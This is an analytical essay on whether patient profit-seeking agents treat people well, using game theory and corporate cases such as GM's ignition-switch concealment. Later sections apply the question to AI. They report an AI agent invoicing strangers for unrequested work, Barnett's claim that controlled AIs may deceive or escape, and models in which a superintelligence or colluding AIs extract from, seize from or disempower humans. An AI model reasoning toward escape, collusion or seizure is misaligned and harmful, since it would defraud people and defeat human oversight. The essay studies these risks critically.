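# Whether far-sighted profit maximisers avoid harmful policies, and whether instrumental rationality leads to morality

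## The question and the terms it needs

An agent that cares only about profit may still have reasons to treat people well. Customers who feel cheated leave, injured people sue, and regulators levy fines. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how often such reasons favour good behaviour, and about whether good behaviour motivated by them counts as moral.

For example, an agent who runs a car company learns that a cheap part in a model already on the road sometimes fails and kills people, and must choose whether to recall it. A recall would be expensive. Staying silent costs the company nothing today and may never cost it anything, since crashes have many causes and nobody outside the company knows about the part.

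General Motors faced a choice very like this. In 2004 and 2005 employees, journalists and customers complained about the ignition switch in some of its small cars, and its engineers turned down a cheap and simple improvement, according to court papers reported by New Jersey 101.5. The danger became plain in the spring of 2012. The company then hid the defect from regulators and the public to "buy time to package, present, explain and manage the issue", as the prosecutor, Preet Bharara, put it. In a later settlement, the company admitted that it had kept silent until about February 2014 about a fault that could stop airbags from deploying, according to a summary by the US Transportation Department's inspector general, *General Motors Agrees to Deferred Prosecution Agreement and a $900 Million Forfeiture*. The US Department of Justice charged the company with concealing material facts and with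 wire fraud, but agreed to seek dismissal of the charges after three years if it kept to the terms. IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) reports 124 confirmed deaths and 275 serious injuries.

General Motors was a large organisation full of people with mixed motives, so its record does not show what a single, perfectly calculating agent would have done. There are three questions about such an agent, and answering yes to one does not settle the others. The first is whether it would disclose the fault if it wanted only profit and looked far ahead. The second is whether it would avoid harming people in general, or only where harm would reduce its profits. A firm that recalls a dangerous car in a country with strong courts might go on selling the same car in a country without them. The third is whether avoiding harm everywhere, because harm was never profitable,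 would amount to morality or only to good business.

### Profit, goals and harm

A profit maximiser is an agent that chooses whatever it expects to earn it the most money over its horizon, the stretch of time it takes into account, and gives no weight to anyone's welfare in itself. Such an agent will be courteous, generous with refunds or strict about safety only when it expects this to earn more than the alternatives. Money is its final goal, the thing it wants for its own sake, and it wants everything else as a means to money. Few human owners fit this description, since most people want money for something else and would give up some of it to avoid killing a customer. The pure case is still useful because it shows how an agent would act if nothing else restrained its pursuit of profit.

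Instrumental rationality is skill at choosing effective means to whatever goals one has. Way's 2012 encyclopedia entry, *Instrumental Rationality*, gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for that person to stop buying cigarettes and spend less time around smokers, and irrational to take no steps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality*, some philosophers treat decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, as the exact version of the same idea. The agent multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability, adds up the products for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. For a profit maximiser, the values are sums of money.

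None of this tests whether the goal is good. A student may intend to pass a class and believe that cheating is the only way, and most of us would still deny that the student ought to cheat. Way uses this case to show how hard it is to get from "this is the means to your end" to "this is what you should do". He also points out that if rationality in action is only skill with means, then being moral is rational only when it is a good means to one's ends. We can apparently imagine cases where it is not, and the car company's choice looks like one of them.

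An exploitative policy is a lasting practice that benefits an agent by making others worse off without their informed consent, through fraud, force, concealment or uncompensated damage. Hiding the faulty part qualifies, because buyers pay for a car they believe to be safe. A bakery that puts its rival out of business by making better bread also makes someone worse off, but hardly anyone would call that exploitation. The concern here is more with practices an agent could keep up for years than with a single lie.

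An externality is a harm to people who are not party to a transaction, such as a pedestrian hit by the faulty car. The driver can refuse to buy another, but the pedestrian is not a customer, so any pressure to protect pedestrians has to come from courts, regulators or public anger.

### Time and probability

Whether silence pays depends on how much the agent minds a cost that lies years away. Economists handle this by discounting. An agent with a discount rate of r per year values a sum X, due in n years, at X/(1 + r)^n today. Suppose the sum is 100 and the wait is ten years:

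| Discount rate | Calculation | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100/1.02^10 | about 82 |
| 20% | 100/1.20^10 | about 16 |

The rate r can also be expressed as a discount factor, δ (delta), equal to 1/(1 + r). This is the weight the agent gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's, about 0.98 at the lower rate and 0.83 at the higher. A far-sighted or patient agent is one whose δ is close to 1.

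Suppose silence about the defect saves 50 today but brings a certain penalty of 100 in ten years. The agent with the 2% rate values that penalty at 82 today and orders the recall, while the agent with the 20% rate values it at 16 and keeps quiet, though neither cares about the drivers. The rate matters less over shorter delays. General Motors agreed to its $900 million forfeiture about three and a half years after the concealment began. Discounted over that period, the forfeiture is worth roughly $840 million at 2% and $475 million at 20%.

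Real penalties are uncertain as well as distant. If only half of such defects ever come to light, the patient agent's expected penalty falls from 82 to 41, and silence that saves 50 becomes the better choice even at 2%. So the argument depends on forecasting as much as on patience. A well calibrated agent's probability estimates match how often things happen, so about half of the wrongs to which it gives a 50% chance of discovery are discovered. Better calibration would give many wrongdoers more reason to be honest, because they underrate their chances of getting caught. But if an agent stays honest only because it overrates those chances, better calibration would remove its reason not to cheat.

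### The prisoner's dilemma

How much someone loses by acting harmfully often depends on how others respond, and the prisoner's dilemma is the usual starting point for thinking about this. Historians of the game usually credit it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on it at the Rand Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners to explain the idea to psychologists. In it, two suspects in separate cells must each decide whether to confess. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both confess.

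A commercial version fits the question better. Two firms agree to swap batches of parts in sealed crates and expect never to deal with each other again. Each can cooperate by sending sound parts or defect by sending junk. In each cell below, the first number is Firm A's payoff and the second is Firm B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

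If Firm B sends sound parts, Firm A gets 3 by doing the same and 5 by sending junk. If B sends junk, A gets 0 by sending sound parts and 1 by sending junk. A gets more by sending junk whatever B does, so game theorists say that defecting (sending junk) *strictly dominates* cooperating (sending sound parts). B faces the same payoffs, so both send junk and each gets 1, though each would have got 3 if both had sent sound parts.

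Greater intelligence would not help players avoid mutual defection in the one-shot game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the argument for defecting requires only that each player know its own payoffs, so even a perfect forecaster would defect. The problem does not depend on selfishness either. Two charities with different causes could both defect, and each would then serve its own cause less well than if both had cooperated.

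Moral philosophers took an interest in the game because each player gains more from the other's cooperation than it loses by its own. When B switches from defecting to cooperating, A gains 3 points if A is cooperating and 4 if A is defecting, whereas A loses only 1 or 2 points by cooperating itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is why the philosopher David Gauthier gave the game a central place in his account of morality. The entry also describes ordinary exchange as having the same structure. If so, any working market has to overcome the dilemma or avoid it.

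Most business dealings are repeated, and when Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, the two did not simply defect throughout. John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, observed that a game with no fixed last round can be described equivalently as one in which players discount later payoffs at a fixed rate or one that has a fixed chance of ending after each round. A discount factor (δ) of 0.9 can therefore represent either a preference for early money or a one-in-ten chance, each round, that the dealings stop. Even a patient firm has, in effect, a low δ if it is on the edge of bankruptcy.

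The hidden defect fits the game only loosely. Unlike the two firms with their crates, a carmaker and a driver can't hurt each other equally, and the driver may never learn that there was anything to retaliate for.

### Good conduct and good motives

Suppose the carmaker does order the recall, purely because it expects silence to cost more. The drivers are as safe as they would be under a manager with a conscience. Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) contains the standard treatment of what might still be missing. Kant describes a merchant who charges everyone the same fixed price, so that a child buys as cheaply as any other customer. The customers get honest service. But a prudent merchant in a busy market has every reason to behave this way, so his honest prices alone don't show that he acts on a principle of honesty. In Kant's terms, he acts in conformity with duty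 without acting *from* duty.

Kant then considers a man in difficulties who is thinking of making a promise he does not mean to keep. The man may reason that lying is risky, because the consequences are hard to foresee and losing others' trust could hurt him more than his present trouble does. He might sensibly adopt a rule of never promising falsely. This is very nearly the argument about far-sighted profit maximisers, and Kant accepts much of it, granting that it is safer to keep to the rule. But he denies that the rule makes the man truthful from duty, because it rests on worry about consequences. He adds that breaking a rule of prudence "can sometimes be very advantageous".

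Kant sets a strict standard for moral motivation, denying true moral worth even to kindness that comes from sympathy, and many readers have thought that this goes too far. One can reject his standard and still distinguish harmless conduct, which concerns what an agent does to people, from moral motivation, which concerns why. The distinction matters in practice because motives determine what an agent does when circumstances change. An agent that refrains from harm because harm would set back its own goals will stop refraining when that is no longer true, while an agent that objects to the harm itself still has a reason to refrain.

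### The positions, and why they matter now

The most optimistic position is that a patient, well-calibrated profit maximiser would treat people decently, because harm drives away the customers, workers and partners on whom its later income depends. Critics reply that some harms are profitable however far ahead the maximiser looks, especially when the victims cannot detect them or cannot retaliate. Others blame badly chosen targets and short-term rewards, which lead managers to pursue a proxy objective (a measurable stand-in, such as quarterly sales) and do damage that a concern for long-run profit would have ruled out.

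The philosophical positions concern reasoning in general. Gauthier argued that an agent who reasons properly about its self-interest will become a "constrained maximiser", disposed to keep fair agreements with others who share that disposition, even when it would gain by breaking one. Kant and his successors hold that reason alone can supply moral goals, whatever the agent wants. Followers of David Hume deny this, as do defenders of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

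For most of its history, this dispute was about people and the firms they run, but people now also give AI agents money and tell them to make more of it. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, a computer, a bank account and 72 hours, with the instruction "Make as much money as you can, starting now." None earned anything from a customer. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices totalling $12,350 for work they had not requested.

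Andon Labs tests AI agents in business. Its *Vending-Bench 2* scores models on a simulated year of trading, and the company has also put models in charge of real shops. In the spring of 2026 it gave an agent running on Google's Gemini a budget of $21,000 and told it to run a profitable café in Stockholm and to be friendly (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). The agent secured permits, opened accounts with wholesalers and advertised for staff. Another agent, at a shop in San Francisco, hired two full-time workers, though Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay.

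The newest of these trials is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which appeared in December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that three leading models each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help, and ran them for 77 hours. Each of the fifteen businesses lost between $18 and $503. The rules forbade cold outreach and required easy refunds, which ruled out some of the ways an agent might have gained at other people's expense.

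These agents are not yet very good at making money, and an AI told to seek profit may have picked up other aims in training, so none of them is strictly a profit maximiser. But their developers must already decide how far to rely on an agent's own calculation of its interests. Improving an agent's forecasts also protects the people it deals with if patience and accurate forecasts are enough to make a profit-seeker decent. Otherwise, better forecasts help the agent find harms that nobody will punish.

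## The case that patience makes profit-seeking agents treat people well

Much of the case for trusting a patient profit maximiser rests on how repeated dealings change the total payoff from cheating. Suppose the two firms with their sealed crates expect to keep swapping parts every month, with no known last delivery, and each finds out what the other sent when it opens the crate. Each swap has the same payoffs as before: 3 each if both trade honestly, 1 each if both send junk, and 5 for a firm that cheats alone, while its partner gets 0.

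### Why honesty pays in repeated dealings

Suppose Firm B sends sound parts until it first receives junk, then sends junk forever. Game theorists call this policy a grim trigger.

If Firm A deals honestly throughout, it gets 3 every month. With a discount factor of δ per month, that income is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

If A cheats now, it gets 5 this month. After that it gets 1 a month, because the best reply to a partner who always sends junk is to send junk as well. Cheating is therefore worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ), and honesty is at least as good when

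3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A δ of 0.5 per month means a discount rate of 100% a month. Almost any firm that expects to be in business next year is more patient than that. B's threat is also believable, because once A is sending junk permanently, B's best reply is to send junk too.

This argument is attractive because it assumes so little. A only has to care about next month's money and foresee how B will react, so good forecasting helps lead A to treat B well. A need not like B, and no court has to step in.

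The threshold depends on how quickly B notices the junk and whether word spreads. If B takes ten months to notice, A collects 5 ten times before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes δ¹⁰ ≥ 0.5, or a δ of about 0.93. A firm with a discount rate of about 130% a year would still meet that condition, but if B never notices, no amount of patience keeps A honest. Gossip lowers the threshold. If A has ten partners like B, cheats one of them and loses the trust of all ten, it gains 2 once and loses 20 a month from then on, so even a δ of 0.1 is enough to keep it honest. But a firm that will lose all ten partners anyway would do better to cheat them all in the same month, which raises the threshold back to 0.5. Gossip therefore protects people better against occasional fraud than against a firm that cheats everyone at once.

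### Patience also makes unfair bargains possible

This example illustrates a general result called the folk theorem. If players are patient enough, a pattern of play can be an equilibrium whenever it gives each player more, on average, than it could secure if the others tried to minimise its payoff. In an equilibrium, no player gains by changing its behaviour alone. In the crate game, each firm can secure 1 by always sending junk. Honest trade gives each firm 3, so it can be an equilibrium if the firms are patient enough, but so can many other patterns.

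In one of them, firm A sends junk every other month and sound parts in between, while firm B sends sound parts every month. If either firm departs from this pattern, both send junk forever. A averages 4 a month and B averages 1.5. B accepts this bad deal because refusing it would leave B with 1 a month.

The arrangement holds only if δ is about 0.84 or higher, whereas honest trade needed only 0.5. The higher threshold comes from B. In the months when A sends sound parts, B could get 5 by cheating, and it refrains only if it cares enough about the poor income it would earn later by keeping to the arrangement. Two firms with a δ between 0.5 and about 0.84 could therefore sustain fair dealing but not this swindle, while two more patient firms could sustain either.

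Sending junk for ever is also an equilibrium at any level of patience, because neither firm can do better by changing course while the other keeps sending junk. The folk theorem therefore shows only that patient firms can cooperate. Whether they do depends on what each expects of the other and on which is better placed to insist on its terms, and a shrewd Firm A would rather insist on 4 than settle for 3. Experiments are needed to find out whether actual AI agents settle on fair dealing when their games repeat.

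### Jensen's rule for companies

In business, the best-known version of the optimistic view comes from the economist Michael Jensen, who did much to persuade companies that their job was to make their shareholders richer. Stakeholder theory, the main rival view, holds that managers should serve everyone with a stake in the firm, including workers, customers and suppliers. Jensen objected that this gives managers several objectives at once. In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2002), he proposed "enlightened value maximization", which keeps much of the structure of stakeholder theory but has managers settle every trade-off between the groups by choosing what would most increase the firm's long-run value.

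A carmaker following this rule would spend another dollar on a safer ignition switch whenever it expected at least a dollar of long-run value in return. Supporters of the rule hope it would spend a good deal, since a company that mistreats the people it relies on will struggle to stay valuable. According to *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025), some commentators treated the idea as a late change of heart by Jensen, whom an obituary blamed for the "greed-is-good era". Another saw "some remarkable similarities with ESG", the movement to judge companies by their environmental, social and governance records.

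The similarity holds only when treating people well is profitable. If a dollar spent on safety would return 90 cents, Jensen's rule forbids spending it, however much the drivers would benefit. The rule gives managers a clear way to decide, but it leads to decent treatment only where the people affected can add to the firm's value or reduce it, so the case for decent treatment also depends on something like the repeated game.

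### Trade and legal rights for AIs

A similar argument about AI starts from the fact that an agent can profit from trade only if it is allowed to trade. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, expects AIs that can plan for the long term to appear soon, some with goals that people do not share. If people respond only with tighter control, such an AI has reason to deceive them or escape. Barnett would give AIs legal freedoms so that they can pursue their goals openly. In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he predicts that such AIs would mostly get jobs and trade their labour for property, and that people could gain too, because trade creates value.

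An AI that wants only paperclips and is about as capable as a person might be switched off if it used fraud or violence, and it could make no paperclips while it was off. If it can earn money and own things, it can buy paperclips instead.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein put this reasoning into a formal model. They start from current law, under which an AI is its developer's property and the developer may switch it off or retrain it at will. An AI that expects this has nothing to lose, so threatening it with further punishment does little. In their model, people and AIs get 3,000 each if they leave each other alone. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack.

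A contract between humans and an AI not to attack each other would be useless, because after an attack there might be no court left to enforce it, and perhaps nobody to sue. But an ordinary court could enforce a smaller contract against either side, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. Salib and Goldstein assume that each completed deal is worth 3 to each side and that the deals continue indefinitely unless someone attacks. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have seized by attacking.

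That calculation leaves out discounting, which the two say would in general only add to the number of deals needed. This is wrong for an impatient agent. An endless series of deals worth 3 each has a present value of 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor from one deal to the next, and this exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Below that, no number of deals is enough. The condition is harder to meet when the parties trade less often. With one deal a year, the agent's discount rate would have to be extraordinarily low, under 0.06%. With one a day, any yearly rate up to about 24% would be low enough.

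Legal rights also affect how patient an agent is. Like a firm on the edge of bankruptcy, an AI that expects retraining next month has a low δ however much it cares about the distant future. Rights it can rely on would raise its δ and give courts something to take away if it broke the law.

Even when δ is high enough, mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because if each side expects the other to attack, attacking gets it 1,000 and holding back gets it nothing. If an AI thinks that people are as likely to attack as to trade, attacking earns it 3,000 on average, and trading earns it half the value of peaceful trade. Peaceful trade would then have to be worth more than 6,000, not just more than 5,000, for the AI to risk it. Salib and Goldstein expect it to be worth far more than that. They also recommend granting rights early, while AIs are still weak, since giving up the chance to exploit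 them would show that people mean to keep the peace.

Supporters of this argument cite a randomised trial as evidence that trade encourages people to treat others well. Israelis who had the opportunity to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. The result is encouraging, but the voters may have come to think differently about their neighbours as well as about their investments. An agent with no feelings about its neighbours could respond only to the effect on its investments.

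Critics' more basic objection is that AIs need not deal with people one at a time. AIs that cared nothing for people could all gain by agreeing to take what people own and share it out. If they are as capable as the argument supposes, they should be good at reaching such agreements, and they could go on honouring their contracts with one another afterwards. An AI might hesitate to join in for fear that the others would turn on it next, but European empires kept treaties and paid debts among themselves for centuries while taking land from other peoples. Salib and Goldstein partly accept the objection, and would deny AIs a right to copy themselves because large numbers of cooperating copies could undo the incentives that rights create.

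Bargaining does not remove the difficulty. In another example, a war would destroy 20% of everything, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side expects 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gives each of them more than that. If the AIs' chance of winning is 90% instead, they expect 72% from war and people expect 8%. Any peaceful division that leaves people between 8% and 28% is better for both sides than fighting. As war becomes less destructive and the AIs more certain to win, that range falls towards zero, so people would avoid war but agree to give up nearly everything.

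### Thompson's superintelligence

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson considers the harder case, in which people cannot defend themselves. He imagines an AI that is far more capable than any person, gives no weight to human welfare and wants to make paperclips. To make them it needs zinc, which people own. If the AI wanted money instead of paperclips, it would be a profit maximiser. Thompson asks when it would buy the zinc and when it would steal it, and he weakens people's position one step at a time.

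Thompson starts with a case where patience plays no part and people are still strong enough to impose sanctions. The agent moves first, and if it steals, people decide whether to punish it. Buying earns the agent less than unpunished theft but more than punished theft, so its choice depends on what it expects people to do. They will punish it only if punishment costs them less than the theft did. If the agent steals zinc worth 10 and it would cost 15 to recover the zinc and impose a penalty, people won't punish it. An agent that forecasts well will predict this and steal. Thompson accepts this result and compares it to the way societies tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would be too expensive.

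Thompson next makes the agent too strong to punish but gives it equally strong rivals, to whom people can move some of their zinc production. The agent can steal everything, which makes people leave for good and reduces its later takings, or it can "skim", taking little enough that people prefer to stay. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft". The rivals compete by robbing people less, much as towns compete for residents by keeping taxes down. Nobody pays for the zinc, though, because skimming always earns more than buying.

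Thompson then considers an agent with no rivals, which leaves people nowhere else to go. He borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a ruler with a secure hold on a whole population has an "encompassing interest" in what it produces, because the ruler's income rises and falls with everyone else's. If the agent takes everything people have this year, they will have less reason to produce next year. It may do better to tax them and leave them enough to make work worthwhile.

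Let S be what the agent gains in the year it seizes everything, s what it gains in each year after a seizure, and T what it gains each year by taxing. Taxing for ever is worth T/(1 − δ), while seizing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The agent taxes when

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ gives T ≥ S − δ(S − s), and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

The numerator is the income the agent gives up this year by taxing instead of seizing. The denominator is the drop in its income the year after a seizure. With S = 100, T = 30 and s = 5, the threshold is 70/95, or about 0.74, so an agent with a yearly discount rate below about 36% would tax.

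Thompson thinks a superintelligence would easily be patient enough, since it has no natural lifespan and can keep backups of itself. That is a fair point about ageing, but an agent that might lose its position to a newer system next year still has a short horizon, and backups would not lengthen it.

In Thompson's last version, the agent has only one chance to deal with people, so it has no future gains to protect. People move first. If they produce a surplus of zinc, the agent steals it. So they produce only what they need to live on, which is hardly worth stealing, and offer to make more if the agent pays in advance. Thompson takes this from Peter Leeson's work on bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. Let E be the value of the purchase to the agent, let I be what the agent would earn by ignoring people, and let β be the weight it gives to the later date when the zinc arrives.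 The agent pays in advance if βE ≥ I. With E = 10 and I = 8, β must be at least 0.8.

Thompson describes people as worse off at each step, but this doesn't match his own payoffs. When the agent pays in advance, people receive the highest payoff in the model, the same as under effective sanctions. This is partly because he ends the game once people deliver the zinc, so an agent too strong for anyone to punish never gets a chance to take its payment back.

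### Taxed for ever

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot impose sanctions, people cannot leave, and the agent is short-sighted. The argument therefore depends heavily on the monopoly case, where patience is people's only remaining protection.

In that case the patient agent never trades. Thompson assumes that taxing brings in more than buying, because the agent takes zinc without paying for it, so the agent prefers taxing to buying at every level of patience. A higher δ can only move it from seizing to taxing. The tax doesn't fund roads or courts, and Thompson himself calls it "a kind of theft" that gives people nothing in return. Patience therefore leads the agent to take people's output by force, year after year, without compensation, which is exploitative by any reasonable definition.

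The condition for taxing has the same formula as the condition for honest trade between the two firms. With S = 5, T = 3 and s = 1, the threshold is again 0.5. The formula gives the condition under which an agent will hold back from taking everything today for the sake of income tomorrow. It cannot be used to determine whether the resulting arrangement is a fair exchange or a protection racket.

Thompson acknowledges that people would be better off with sanctions, and he applies the same reasoning to slavery. A patient slave-owning agent would provide food, healthcare and education if these raised the value of what it could extract, so self-interest would be "a shield against gratuitous cruelty". But that shield would not cover cruelty that increased what the agent could extract. Human slave owners also had a long-run interest in what their slaves produced, and many used the whip to increase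 it.

The agent might still take less than it could. Thompson notes that rulers have sometimes limited their own powers so that their subjects would invest, and an agent might commit itself to a fixed tax or a cap on its share if people would then produce enough extra zinc. Life under such a ruler could be tolerable, and far better than extinction, though how tolerable would depend on how much more people produced when treated well.

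### When people can be replaced

In the monopoly case, whether patience protects people depends on s, the agent's yearly income after a seizure. Thompson has reason to think s is low, since people who have lost everything produce little. But suppose that after seizing the mines, the agent can run them with machines and earn 40 a year, more than the 30 it could have raised in tax. The threshold for δ becomes (100 − 30)/(100 − 40), or about 1.17. Since δ is always below 1, the agent will seize the mines however patient it is.

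| Yearly discount rate | Tax for ever | Seize, with s = 5 | Seize, with s = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90 | 110 | 180 |
| 5% | 630 | 200 | 900 |
| 1% | 3,030 | 600 | 4,100 |

The impatient agent at the top of the table seizes whether people are hard or easy to replace. The two patient agents tax when people are hard to replace, but seize when they are easy to replace. In that case the patient agents gain more from seizing than the impatient agent does, because they value the extra 10 a year more.

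Thompson rules this case out by assumption. He ranks the agent's payoffs S > T > s > E, where E is the yearly gain from buying, and setting s at 40 violates T > s. The ranking is reasonable within his model, because the agent can make zinc only through people. It is much less safe to assume for a superintelligence, and even ordinary businesses can break it. A restaurant beside a busy railway station can serve bad food at high prices to travellers who will never come back, because tomorrow's trains will bring more. Its income after cheating today's customers is about the same as before, so it has little to gain by patience.

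Thompson replies in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage. Even an agent that makes zinc better than people do might have more valuable uses for its computing power, such as interstellar engineering, and would then gain by leaving the zinc to them. Salib and Goldstein explain the principle with a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it, even though the accountant needs an hour.

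The example shows that people could still be worth hiring when machines do every job better, but not that they would be worth the resources they use. The lawyer cannot take over the accountant's house and food supply and put them to better use, whereas an all-powerful agent could do that with the land, energy and materials that people live on. Salib and Goldstein recognise this problem. If computer chips limit an AI's work, people are not in its way, because they can live without advanced chips. If energy is the limit, they write, the AI would have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

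The agent's income after a seizure, s, could also rise over time as machines improve, and each year the agent could compare taxing again with seizing. With S at 100, T at 30 and a discount rate of 5%, it would seize once s passed 26.5, even though the machines would still earn it slightly less than the people had.

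## The case that harm can pay however far ahead an agent looks

A patient agent looks after whatever will bring it income later. Critics of the optimistic view accept this but point out that it protects only people who can reduce that income, as customers can by leaving and workers can by striking. A villager downstream of a chemical plant may have no way to affect the owner's income, and the owner doesn't need the villager any more when planning for the next century than when planning for the next quarter.

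### When a harmful practice pays

A short calculation shows which harms patience prevents. Suppose a company earns π a year honestly and could earn an extra g a year through a harmful practice, such as hiding a defect. Discovery occurs at a constant rate of h a year. If h is 0.02, discovery takes 50 years on average and has about an 18% chance of happening in the first ten. When the practice is discovered, the company pays a fine of F and goes out of business.

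The company discounts later income at a rate of r a year. The algebra is simpler if it does so continuously, so that a sum due in t years is worth e^(−rt) times its face value today. The chance that nobody has discovered the practice by then is e^(−ht). Until discovery, the company earns π + g a year and runs an expected fine of hF a year, so the business is worth

∫₀^∞ (π + g − hF) e^(−(r + h)t) dt = (π + g − hF)/(r + h).

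An honest business is worth π/r. Harm therefore pays when

(π + g − hF)/(r + h) > π/r.

Multiplying both sides by r(r + h), subtracting rπ and dividing by r gives

g > h(F + π/r).

The left side is the yearly gain from the harm. The right side is the yearly rate of discovery multiplied by the cost of discovery, which is the fine plus the present value of the honest income the company would lose.

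Suppose g is 10, h is 0.02, F is 300 and π is 40, with all the sums in millions.

| Discount rate r | Honest business, π/r | h(F + π/r) | Better choice, with g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 14 | Honesty |
| 20% | 200 | 10 | Neither |
| 30% | 133 | 8.7 | Harm |

The optimists are right about this company. As r falls, π/r grows without limit, so if discovery is possible and would end the business, a low enough discount rate will keep the company honest. But that rate may have to be very low. If such practices were discovered only once in 500 years, it would have to be below about 0.85%.

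Now suppose that the victims are not customers. Discovery brings the fine and puts a stop to the practice, but the business carries on as before. The company earns π either way, so π drops out of the comparison, and the practice adds (g − hF)/(r + h) to the company's value. That is positive whenever

g > hF.

Harm pays here because 10 is greater than 6, and it pays at every level of patience because the discount rate no longer appears in the test. More patient companies even value the practice more: it is worth 12.5 million to a company with a 30% discount rate and 100 million to one with a 2% rate.

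When harmful conduct is discovered, the consequences usually fall somewhere between ruin and no loss at all. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2010), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied 40 cases in which British regulators penalised listed companies or their subsidiaries. The regulators normally announced nothing until they had settled the penalty, so investors learned of the offence and the fine on the same day. Any fall in the company's value beyond the fine and compensation therefore measures lost reputation. This reputational loss averaged 2.31% of the company's value when the victims were customers or investors. When the victims were outsiders, there was no measurable reputational loss, although the fines were slightly larger relative to the company's value.

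Only 14 of the cases involved outsiders, and the offences, such as weak checks against money laundering, were mild compared with a lethal defect. But the pattern matches most earlier research, much of it American. Even angry customers did far less damage than is assumed in the first version of the test. If discovery cost the company in the example 2.31% of its honest income instead of all of it, harm would pay at any discount rate above about 0.5%.

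### How better forecasts can help an agent do harm

An agent usually has to estimate h. Suppose a company could adopt any of ten harmful practices. Each would earn 10 million a year and risk a fine of 300 million, and none would drive away customers. The discovery rates run from 1% a year for the safest practice to 10% for the riskiest, but the company cannot tell which is which. The average rate is 5.5%, so a practice chosen at random has an expected fine of 16.5 million a year, and the company adopts none of them. A company that could estimate each rate accurately would adopt the three safest and expect to gain 12 million a year.

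Better calibration would also stop some companies from taking risks they now underrate. Overall, companies would avoid the harms that lose them money, and the remaining harms would be those that victims and regulators are worst at catching.

Many firms may currently behave better than an accurate calculation would justify. For *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (2019), Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues worked with Uruguay's tax authority to send letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms. In a later survey, firms that had been told nothing about audits put their chance of being audited at 40.7% on average, when the true figure was about 11.7%. Letters that gave the official figures lowered these estimates. Yet the firms that received them paid about 7% more value added tax over the next year than firms that received a plain letter, and it made no difference whether the letter quoted a higher or a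 lower chance of an audit. The researchers concluded that the letters worked by frightening people, as a scarecrow frightens birds.

A firm caught evading had to pay the missing tax plus a penalty of about 31%. A firm that hid 100 in tax could therefore expect to pay about 15 at the true audit rate, and only 53 at the rate the firms believed in. Unless evasion greatly raised the chance of an audit, a profit maximiser would have evaded at either rate. Businesses in Uruguay evade only about a quarter of the tax, according to an estimate the researchers cite. A well-calibrated agent without fear or scruples would have no reason to pay the other three quarters.

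### Harm that nobody traces and penalties that nobody can pay

Harm is most obviously profitable when the rate of detection is low, and an agent can lower that rate itself. If spending 1 million a year on concealment would cut h from 2% to 1%, it would reduce the expected fine by 3 million a year, so a profit maximiser would spend the money. It would choose concealment over a safety measure that achieved the same reduction for 2 million, though only the safety measure would prevent any injuries.

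Penalties can also be larger than the offender can pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish this "judgment proof" problem from the "disappearing defendant" problem, in which nobody brings the offender to court. In the standard analysis, Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes him liable for $30,000, because he loses everything in both cases. An electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars' worth of damage, since it can lose only the $100 million.

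In the test, this caps the cost of discovery. Suppose the company in the example moves its harmful practice into a subsidiary with 50 million in assets, and the courts will not pursue the parent. The expected penalty is then at most 1 million a year, against a gain of 10 million, whether the practice does 300 million in damage or 30 billion.

Some American courts used to make parent companies pay to clean up their insolvent subsidiaries' pollution under fairly broad conditions. The Supreme Court narrowed those conditions in *United States v. Bestfoods*, which created something close to an experiment. Akey and Appel (2019), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in regions where the ruling changed the law with plants in regions that already had a narrow rule. Over the next five years, toxic emissions into the ground rose by 5–9% at plants where the law had changed, relative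 to the others. These plants had not measurably increased production, but they had cut back on changes to the production process that reduce pollution. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries closer to insolvency.

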